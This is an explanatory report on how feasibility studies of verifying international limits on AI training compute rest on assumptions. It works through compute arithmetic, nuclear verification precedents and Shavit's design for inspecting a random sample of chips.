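# Assumptions behind feasibility studies of verifying international limits on AI training

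## What it means to verify a limit on AI training

Verifying a limit on AI training means checking that a state or company is keeping its promise to hold its training of AI systems below an agreed amount of computation. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has studied whether rival states could check each other's compliance well enough to sign an agreement. Most of them conclude that this is possible, either now or after some years of engineering, but they start from different assumptions and mean quite different things by "verifiable".

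### Compute, chips and data centers

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output on a huge body of examples. Each adjustment is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers with a decimal point, and the total over a training run is the run's training compute. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

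Developers train models on AI chips, processors built for data centers. Researchers usually measure a mixed stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Gaming cards can do the same arithmetic, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training, leaves them out because they exchange data with one another more slowly. That speed matters because a large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers split its weights across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step.

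A cluster is a group of chips that work together. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so 1,000 draw about 1 megawatt.

The physical bulk of AI computing is the reason for building an agreement around compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that AI chips are specialized and hard to run in large numbers without a sizable building, whereas algorithms and data take up very little space and electricity has many other uses. But the building reveals little about the work inside. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an AI company uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. Shavit adds that training a model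 for social benefit needs the same hardware as training one for crime, since the difference is in the code and data.

### From chips to FLOP

To get from hardware to training compute takes one multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives this formula for estimating a model's training compute from its reported training time. The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure. For the H100, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 989.4 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵. Utilization is the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* calls 30% a reasonable baseline. *DES-LOC* (2025),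 a paper on training with little communication between chips, cites work that reached 50% even on models with a trillion weights.

At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s together perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | Days | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
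| 1,000 | 30 | 30% | 0.78 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 30 | 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 300 | 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 30 | 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 | 365 | 40% | 0.10 × 10²⁴ |

Chips and time trade off one for one, so a party can reach the same total with a tenth of the chips by running them ten times as long. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector who knew the exact number of chips and days, but not the utilization, could not tell whether the 1,000-chip run exceeded it. A cautious approach is to count every chip-hour at peak speed. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on training decision models, uses this method to convert about 6,300 chip-hours on an Alibaba device, at a reference rate of 123 trillion FLOP per second, into 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The paper labels the result "peak-equivalent" because the number of operations actually executed depends on the speed achieved.

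The last row of the table shows why very low limits would be hard to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. One such cluster reaches 10²³ FLOP if it runs for a year.

Total training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For language models, it is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (the word fragments the model processes in training), a rule of thumb that *DES-LOC* also uses. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what the 1,000 H100s deliver in their month. An inspector can thus compare the computation the hardware could have done with the computation the owner reports, and any large gap is computation the owner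 has not yet explained.

### Caps, bans and duties to declare

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses "compute cap" to mean an upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI, which the parties raise in steps as agreed conditions are met. A cap can also apply to hardware, such as the maximum capacity for data centers that Wasil and colleagues consider. A hardware cap is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and multiply by the peak rate without knowing what the chips compute. It is also less precise, because it limits even clusters that only answer customers' questions.

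A ban on training runs above a threshold applies to each run separately, and here the hardware total is not enough. In two months the 1,000 H100s could complete two lawful runs of 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a single unlawful one of 1.8 × 10²⁴ (with the line again at 10²⁴). The chips, the power bill and the calendar look the same in both cases. What separates them is whether the second month's work carried on from the first month's weights. (A cap on the compute of each single run, which is how Finke uses the term, amounts to the same rule and brings the same difficulty.)

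A reporting requirement means that training runs must be declared, but it forbids none of them. Shavit lists such requirements among the rules that monitoring could support, along with bans and approval requirements. A violation is an omission or a false entry, so inspectors must establish that the list of runs is complete and true. Verifying a ban requires the same list, because nobody can rule out a forbidden run without knowing where the large amounts of compute went. Some proposals combine these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban above one threshold and approval with monitoring in a band below it.

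None of these rules directly limits what AI systems can do. Finke expects progress to continue under a cap through better data and algorithms. For Baker and colleagues, whether a rule of the form "fewer than X operations" serves its purpose is a separate, unsolved problem. A study can therefore find that such a rule is verifiable without showing that it would serve its purpose.

### Prover, Verifier and three tasks

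*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an ideal scheme keeps both sides' most important secrets safe. Protecting these secrets makes verification hard because it rules out the obvious method of letting foreign inspectors read all the code, data and weights.

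Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The Prover has to show that it complies, and the Verifier checks. The Prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the Verifier may be another government or an international body. In a treaty between two rivals, each would be both Prover and Verifier. Shavit further assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule if it gains by doing so, but only as long as it can still appear compliant. Under that assumption, refusing the Verifier's checks is itself a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Scher and colleagues leave it to sanctions and other enforcement to deal with a state that breaks the agreement openly.

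The Verifier's work divides into three tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten, who build on Scher and colleagues, make this split the frame of their survey.

One task is to check how the Prover uses its declared chips, the chips it has reported. The Prover might misreport a run, accurately report a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices, or run declared chips for hours it doesn't report. The Verifier can use on-site inspectors, power meters and re-execution, which means running part of a reported computation again to see whether it gives the reported result. These checks let the Verifier determine the utilization and seconds in the formula.

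Another approach is to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data center. This looks manageable at present because so few firms can make the chips. TSMC alone fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

The Verifier's remaining task is to find undeclared chips, without a report to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if new chips are tracked successfully, this search has to succeed only once, when the agreement takes effect, because no further chips escape tracking afterwards. But any chips the search misses will remain outside the agreement.

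Baker and colleagues cut the problem slightly differently, into declared and undeclared uses of compute, and draw a consequence that holds for either division. A sensible cheat picks the task at which the Verifier is worst. Suppose a Verifier would catch 95% of violations on declared chips, 90% of diversions of new chips and 20% of hidden clusters. The detection probability of the whole arrangement is then about 20%, and further improvement in the 95% changes nothing. (Baker and colleagues add a caveat: a Prover might also spread small violations over several tasks, and the rule of the weakest link ignores this.)

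### Four assumptions

Anyone who judges whether all this is feasible has to assume something about four matters, and authors do not always state what they assume.

A required detection probability means little without a size of violation and a deadline. Shavit gives all three in a worked table, which specifies a 90% chance of catching a run above a stated size within 30 days. Wasil and colleagues ask for "early" and "reliable" warning but give no figure for either. Baker and colleagues mention 90% in passing, but as an example of how confident a Verifier might want to be that the Prover is complying. That confidence depends on the Verifier's prior trust as well as the probability of detection. Suppose a check catches 90% of violations and never flags a compliant Prover. After a clean result, a Verifier who initially saw a 50% chance of cheating would put the chance of compliance at 91%, while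 one who initially saw an 80% chance of cheating would put it at only 71%. A Verifier with less trust therefore needs better detection, and these agreements are meant for situations where trust is low.

The time available for discovery may also shrink as a pause goes on. Gan models a pause during which both sides keep adding chips. In his illustrative numbers, the trailing side would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, so a delay in discovery that was acceptable in the first year could be too long by the third.

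Feasibility studies also make assumptions about how the parties behave and what access they grant. Wasil and colleagues sort their methods by the access required: some need no permission from the suspected state, some need its consent to inspections, and some need rules on chip design. Shavit's design, in which inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips, is meant to withstand government hackers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions are more robust, according to IAPS, a research institute with two contributors to the report.

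Studies also differ on when the technology for verification will be ready. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", while Baker and colleagues write that states could "eventually" verify compliance. These claims are closer than they look, because access can substitute for technology. Scher and Thiergart write that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that inspectors inside data centers can often do the job instead. A study that gives an earlier date may therefore only be assuming that inspectors will have more access. Scher and colleagues also believe that waiting would weaken the agreement, since algorithms would improve and chips would spread more widely.

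Finally, verification depends on how complete the chip count is. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs, and that governments might not even be able to locate some of them. These chips set the minimum size of training run that his system can detect. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, and the conversion formula supports this. If a country holds a million H100s and the count is 99% complete, 10,000 are missing. At 40% utilization, those can do 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

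### What "verifiable in principle" can mean

In the weakest sense, verification is feasible if no known law of physics or proof in computer science rules it out and every known difficulty has a conceivable solution. Even then, developing it could take decades or fail.

A stronger sense is that a written design exists, specifying which devices, records and inspections would do each task and why they would catch a cheat. Shavit comes close to this with what he calls a "high-level solution design", which he says isolates open problems whose solution would be enough for a working system. He says that if some of them prove unsolvable, the design must change or offer weaker guarantees. Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every implementation challenge they identified, but state that many of the technologies involved "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

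In the strongest sense, a limit can be verified only once engineers have built a verification system and run it on thousands of chips, and capable people with time and money have tried to cheat it and failed. Security engineers highly value such tests, known as red-teaming, because a sound design can still fail in the hardware. According to Shavit, it is common knowledge in hardware security that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, so he adds physical inspections. One such protection is Confidential Computing, a chip feature meant to run a program on private data without revealing the data. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of it to be open to hacking.

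None of these authors claims verification in the strongest sense. Wasil and colleagues leave red-teaming to future work. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the monitoring devices they describe, both on chips and attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues use the most confident wording, "technically sufficient", but they offer it as a belief about a regime with on-site inspectors, which no state has yet tried.

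## How nuclear agreements decided what detection was good enough

States have argued since the 1950s about how much cheating a nuclear agreement may leave undetected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went furthest in quantifying an answer. It uses accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, together called "safeguards", to check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs.

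### How the IAEA builds a number

The model agreement behind these inspections left its key terms undefined. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts worked on them for several years. In 1977 the group submitted estimates for the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm.

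The amount that matters is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot exclude that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time allowed starts from the "conversion time", which a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA gives these values in its 2022 safeguards glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
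|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that a cheating state has its factories ready, has tested its processes and has already built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the usual interval between inspections as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even the shortest interval is longer than the conversion time for metal, though the IAEA also inspects at random times.

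For the most sensitive material at declared facilities, Baker gives the required detection probability as 90% in one place and 90–95% in another. The workload this creates is easy to calculate. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state empties four cans to get its 8 kg. An inspector who opens a random fraction f of the cans misses all four with a probability of about (1 − f)⁴. For a 90% chance of detection, that has to equal 0.1, so f is 0.44 and the inspector opens about 440 cans. If the state instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a random sample of 28 is enough, but now the inspector's instruments must notice that a can is 5% short. (Shavit's design for AI chips uses the same kind of sampling.)

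The number of cans an inspector must open therefore depends heavily on the significant quantity. Baker reports that critics think the official amounts are too high by a factor of perhaps two to eight. If a bomb needs only 4 kg, the state needs to empty only two cans, and the inspector must open about 680 to keep the same 90% chance of detection.

These probabilities apply to material that a state has declared. For secret facilities, *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* expects the IAEA to set its targets as a frequency of analyses and site visits. Such targets measure effort, so an agency can meet them without knowing its chance of finding anything. Baker concludes that, in practice, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. The nuclear precedent therefore offers no detection probability for hidden facilities,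 which correspond to the undeclared data centers that an AI agreement would have to address.

### Three inspections or seven

Underground explosions were the obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs record them, but seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks.

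The number of annual inspections the United States sought fell from 20 in August 1960 to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. During that period, the US negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side apparently concluded that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept the lower "offer", which ended his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By April 1963, the United States and Britain were reportedly offering a total of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

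It is hard to say how much the four extra inspections would have improved the chance of catching a secret test. If the instruments left 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them caused by a bomb, inspectors who picked sites at random would find it 4% of the time with three visits and 10% with seven. In practice they would pick the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both figures by an unknown amount. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that scientists knew very little about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. But The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that progress in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

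According to an article about AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgment about how much remaining doubt a government should accept. The official history fits this interpretation, since officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow two or three on-site inspections a year. The negotiators then limited the ban to tests they could verify from outside, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly raise the compute threshold until only data centers visible to satellites could cross it, but they would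 then permit every training run below the threshold.

### "Effective verification"

The United States later put its standard into words. Under "effective verification", monitoring is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. As a condition, this reads:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

The standard does not fix how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect. Ten hidden missiles would hardly matter between two states with thousands of warheads, but a state's first bomb matters a great deal, so the IAEA has good reason to use a single bomb as its unit. A state can also meet the standard by responding faster, so one that keeps its forces ready can accept slower detection.

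Judgments about whether detection was good enough also depended on how much a country would gain from a violation. Baker describes a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia that had no verification methods of its own. US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify it, except in the years when an older treaty's inspections were also in force. They expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain.

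Domestic political opinion also shapes how much verification is enough. The 2010 New START treaty provided for sharing data from missile test flights. Its chief US negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, recalls that verification did not need the data but that some senators were determined to have it.

### What Baker concludes for AI

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, examined three types of nuclear agreement: pledges by states without nuclear weapons never to build them, bans on nuclear tests, and limits on the missiles, bombers and warheads of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). For each type, he reviewed the verification methods, the record of catching violations and the politics of the negotiations.

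The strongest widely used system of each type has had no known major failure, but earlier, weaker systems did fail. The original IAEA safeguards focused on declared facilities and did not reveal the secret ones that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. (Inspectors did discover that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it first declared.) Iraq's program, which operated in buildings next to declared facilities, came close to producing a bomb, and outsiders discovered it only through the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated an "Additional Protocol" that gives inspectors access to many more places.

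The good record of the stronger systems is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few states have tested them. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or operate secret nuclear fuel facilities while under an Additional Protocol, and of at most a few serious violations for any of the strongest systems. A system that catches only half of all violations would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Baker also acknowledges that the public would not know about a program that stayed secret. The small number of known attempts may mean that the systems deter cheating, or that few states wanted to cheat.

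He expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, using mechanisms built into those chips. He argues that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those overcome in nuclear agreements.

He considers three difficulties. The first is secrecy, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. The second is cost. By his rough calculations, the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no more than what states accept for IAEA inspections, provided that consumer chips offer no loophole. (The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.) The third is the lack of legal authority and precedent, which nuclear negotiators overcame step by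 step. For example, the IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all declared facilities in a state.

The conclusion depends on two preparations that Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets. Governments would also have to set up an early, incomplete verification system that is legally flexible enough for them to close its gaps when the political will arises.

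The first preparation contains most of the engineering problem. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system faced a similar or greater one and was still adopted and succeeded. That is evidence about what states will tolerate, not about whether a chip mechanism would catch a determined cheat. Baker relies on Shavit's design for the second question, so the two studies are not independent support for technical feasibility.

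### What would AI's significant quantity be?

Uranium and plutonium are unusually well suited to a numerical detection target because they are rare, they emit radiation, and the amount needed for a bomb has a physical basis.

The natural quantity to use for AI is training compute, but a given amount produces more capability as algorithms improve. Baker suggests updating any threshold for this reason. If developers needed two-thirds less compute each year to reach the same capability (an illustrative rate), a threshold would be too high by a factor of eight in just under two years, which matches the largest error that critics allege in the IAEA's quantities. AI also has no clear counterpart to "one bomb" as a starting point, so a regulator would first have to decide which capability is intolerable and then estimate the smallest training run that could produce it.

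The deadline is harder to set as well. The form of the nuclear material tells an inspector roughly how long conversion takes. With AI chips, the time depends on how many of them the cheat has. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes:

| Hidden H100s | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 3 |

An inspector would have to know the size of a cluster before finding it. The fastest clusters are the easiest to detect because they use so much power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts.

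Once training ends, a violator can copy the trained model. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Diverted plutonium, by contrast, is still a metal that inspectors can search for, and swabs from a building's surfaces can reveal past nuclear work. Inspectors who reach a data center too late can shut it down, but they cannot be sure they have found every copy of the weights.

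If a model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, detection and response both have to happen before the training run ends. If governments need two weeks to examine the evidence and act, a Verifier facing 10,000 hidden H100s has about 15 days to find them. The deadline may be later if the advantage comes from using the model on a large scale, because that takes many chips and some time, and inspectors may still find the chips. An agreement meant to stop one state from catching up with another, which takes about six to twelve months in Gan's illustrative numbers, could therefore allow slower detection than one meant to prevent a particular model from being trained.

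An agreement on AI training would also need to specify an acceptable false alarm rate, the fourth of the IAEA's parameters. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centers every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would lead to ten false accusations a month between governments that already distrust each other.

States have not agreed on any of these numbers for AI. An article in War on the Rocks sketches a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs, in which the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. It rates them on technical, institutional and political feasibility and on how soon they could be introduced, but not on detection probability.

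Shavit's worked table comes closest to setting a detection target, but it is an example in a research design. Its 30-day deadline would also be too long for some violations, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each in that time.

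## Shavit's 2023 design for inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit's table is part of a design in which inspectors pick some of a country's AI chips at random, read from each one a log of what its memory held at certain past moments, and require the owner to account for those contents. Inspectors can expose a forbidden training run by examining just one of the chips used for it.

Shavit's design only works if chip owners cannot falsify the logs, if they keep a full record of each training run, and if somebody knows how many chips there are.

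### The steps of the design

The log would come from the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the owner's programs. At random moments the firmware would pause the chip and copy the part of its memory that holds model weights. Since engineers split a large model across many chips, each copy contains only a slice of the weights. The values in that slice change with every training step, so the copy works as a fingerprint of the run at that moment. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could prepare for it.

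The copy goes into the owner's storage. For the inspectors, the firmware keeps only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but in practice nobody can find other data that match it or reconstruct the data from it. The owner therefore cannot pass off a different copy later, and the inspectors learn nothing about the model from the hash.

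During training, the owner also saves a "training transcript". It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the full set of weights). For each hash that a chip has logged, the owner has to supply a hashed version of the transcript for the run that produced it. This applies to small runs too, because an inspector can't tell from a slice of weights how large the run was.

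If the transcript is genuine, the Verifier can add up the computation in it and compare the total with the limit. Shavit thinks it would be hard to invent another transcript that leads to the same slice, because a slice contains millions or billions of values and training produces them almost deterministically. He calls this plausible but does not prove it.

Inspectors then visit the data center, or the owner sends the servers to a neutral site, which may be more acceptable if the owner doesn't want foreigners in the building. The inspectors check that the chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A damaged chip is also evidence. Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware leave physical traces that would be nearly impossible to hide.

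Inspectors need a complete list of AI chips to draw a random sample. Shavit proposes that a group of governments keep a directory of these chips and their owners, beginning at the factories. In 2023, he counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or less, which efficient training requires. Monitors would count each plant's output and follow it through cutting and packaging to the buyer, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. Owners would report resales and losses, and the serial-number checks would show whether the directory was still accurate.

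### How many chips inspectors have to examine

Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips took part in a violation. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses them with probability 1 − f. After n independent picks, the probability of having missed every time is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the chips took part, inspectors would need about 298 inspections (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99) for a 95% chance of finding one. That holds whether the country owns 30,000 chips or 3 million.

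The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a guilty chip when they examine one. If they recognized one only half the time, they would need about 598 inspections instead of 298. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that run language models for customers, uses the same calculation with a much weaker test. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and each check detects only 1% of the false answers, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the company.

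A limit on training compute fixes the size of a run and leaves its share of the chips open, so the size of the stock does matter. The same run takes up a smaller share of a larger stock. Shavit's calculation puts this in place of f:

f = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × m))

Here H is the training compute of the run, a is the FLOP one chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips on the list. The first factor is the share of chips the run occupies. The second is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of m days, if the firmware takes r snapshots a day on average. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days, which makes the second factor 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.

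Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed one H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. Multiplying by 95% gives 0.298%, and for a 90% chance of detection inspectors need 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month. Shavit's annual figures for other runs and stocks, all for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of the run, include these:

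| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of all chips every year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's, but very few to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

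Shavit assumes that the violator uses every chip at its peak rate, which probably makes the inspectors' job look harder than it is. At 40% utilization, the run in the example would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so 308 inspections would be enough instead of 771.

Another assumption has the opposite effect. A snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped training there. The stated 90% chance of detection therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. To have the same chance of catching a run that goes just over the limit, inspectors have to put half the limit into the formula, which roughly doubles their work.

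Shavit also examined whether a violator could reduce its chance of detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Lengthening a run lowers the chance by less than 5%, because it also gives inspectors more rounds of sampling. Shortening the run raises the chance.

For an international agreement, Shavit treats all the world's chip owners as one, since several companies might each contribute a few chips to a single run. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. He assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, which gives 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require well over 2,000 inspectors, so the number needed is comparable to the IAEA's only if the limit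 is high.

### Chips that are missing from the directory

All of these probabilities are conditional on the run having used registered chips. Inspectors cannot draw a chip that isn't on their list. If u is the probability that the violator used unregistered chips, the chance of detection becomes:

P = (1 − u) × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]

If there is a 40% chance that the run took place on unregistered chips, and it otherwise used 1% of the registered ones, the chance of detecting it with 298 inspections is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. Inspecting ten times as many chips would raise this only to 60%.

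The inspectors would miss 43% of violations, 40 percentage points because the run used unregistered chips and 3 because of bad luck with the sample. If the Verifier knew that a violation had occurred and the inspectors had found nothing, it should therefore be about 93% sure that the run used unregistered chips. It would do better to look for those than to inspect more of the registered ones.

The 40% figure is an illustration, and Shavit gives no estimate. Monitoring the factories is meant to push u towards zero for new chips, but it doesn't cover chips already sold. The value of u can also change, because a sensible cheater will switch to unregistered chips as inspections of registered ones improve.

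### A Prover that cheats only in secret

The chance of being caught deters only a party that fears being caught. Shavit calls such a party a covert adversary, a term from cryptography that Aumann and Lindell introduced in 2007 in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They were studying how parties that distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Existing methods were designed either for parties that follow the instructions while trying to snoop, which is often too trusting, or for parties that may do anything, which makes protection very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall in between, because they would cheat if they didn't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

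Their definition gives a protocol a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability with which it catches an attempt to cheat, and designers can choose this number. In the basic version of their own protocol, one party prepares two copies of its work and the other checks one at random, which catches cheating half the time. Using ten copies raises the factor to 90%.

Whether a given probability of detection, P, deters cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose that a successful violation brings a gain G, and that detection wipes out the gain and brings a loss L. Cheating is then worthwhile on average if (1 − P) × G is larger than P × L. At a detection probability of 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. At 57%, it only has to be more than about 1.3 times the loss. The unregistered chips in the example above therefore weaken deterrence by a much larger factor than they reduce the probability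 of detection.

Detection probably would not cancel the violator's gain. Aumann and Lindell distinguish protocols in which a detected cheater may still get what it wanted from stricter ones in which it gets nothing. Shavit's table resembles the weaker kind, since inspectors may discover the run up to 30 days after it ends, when the violator already has the model. If the violator keeps the gain either way, cheating with a 95% chance of detection still benefits it on average whenever the model is worth more than 95% of the penalty. To catch a run before it is complete, Shavit suggests that the Verifier set the threshold in the formula at a fraction of the real limit and sample continuously.

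A state that would refuse inspection or leave the agreement is a different kind of opponent. In Aumann and Lindell's basic definition, a party that stops halfway may count as a cheat, and they doubt that an honest party could blame a crashed computer. Shavit's rule that refusal indicates guilt applies the same idea to inspections. The rule settles what the other side should conclude from a refusal, but it doesn't get an inspector into the building, and Shavit acknowledges that the system "requires continuous participation and consent by the Prover".

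A national regulator can fine or prosecute a company that shuts inspectors out, but between states the main penalty may be that the other side stops complying too. A government willing to look guilty can expel the inspectors and keep its chips. The other side would know at once, so the sampling rate doesn't affect what happens next. The design therefore suits an agreement that both sides want to preserve but might be tempted to cheat on.

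### How to check a training transcript

The inspections fail if an owner can explain a snapshot with a false transcript. To check transcripts, Shavit borrows from "proof-of-learning", a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They designed it so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it, and so that a company that outsources training could check that the work was done correctly.

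In their method, the trainer saves the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. The Verifier then does what is called re-execution. It picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and compares the result with the later one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier checks only a sample here too.

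The two results will not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even correctly repeating the same kind of computation may give slightly different results, and that small differences accumulate over a training run. The Verifier therefore has to accept any result within a certain distance of the reported weights. If the allowed distance is too small, honest developers fail the test, and if it is too large, some false transcripts pass.

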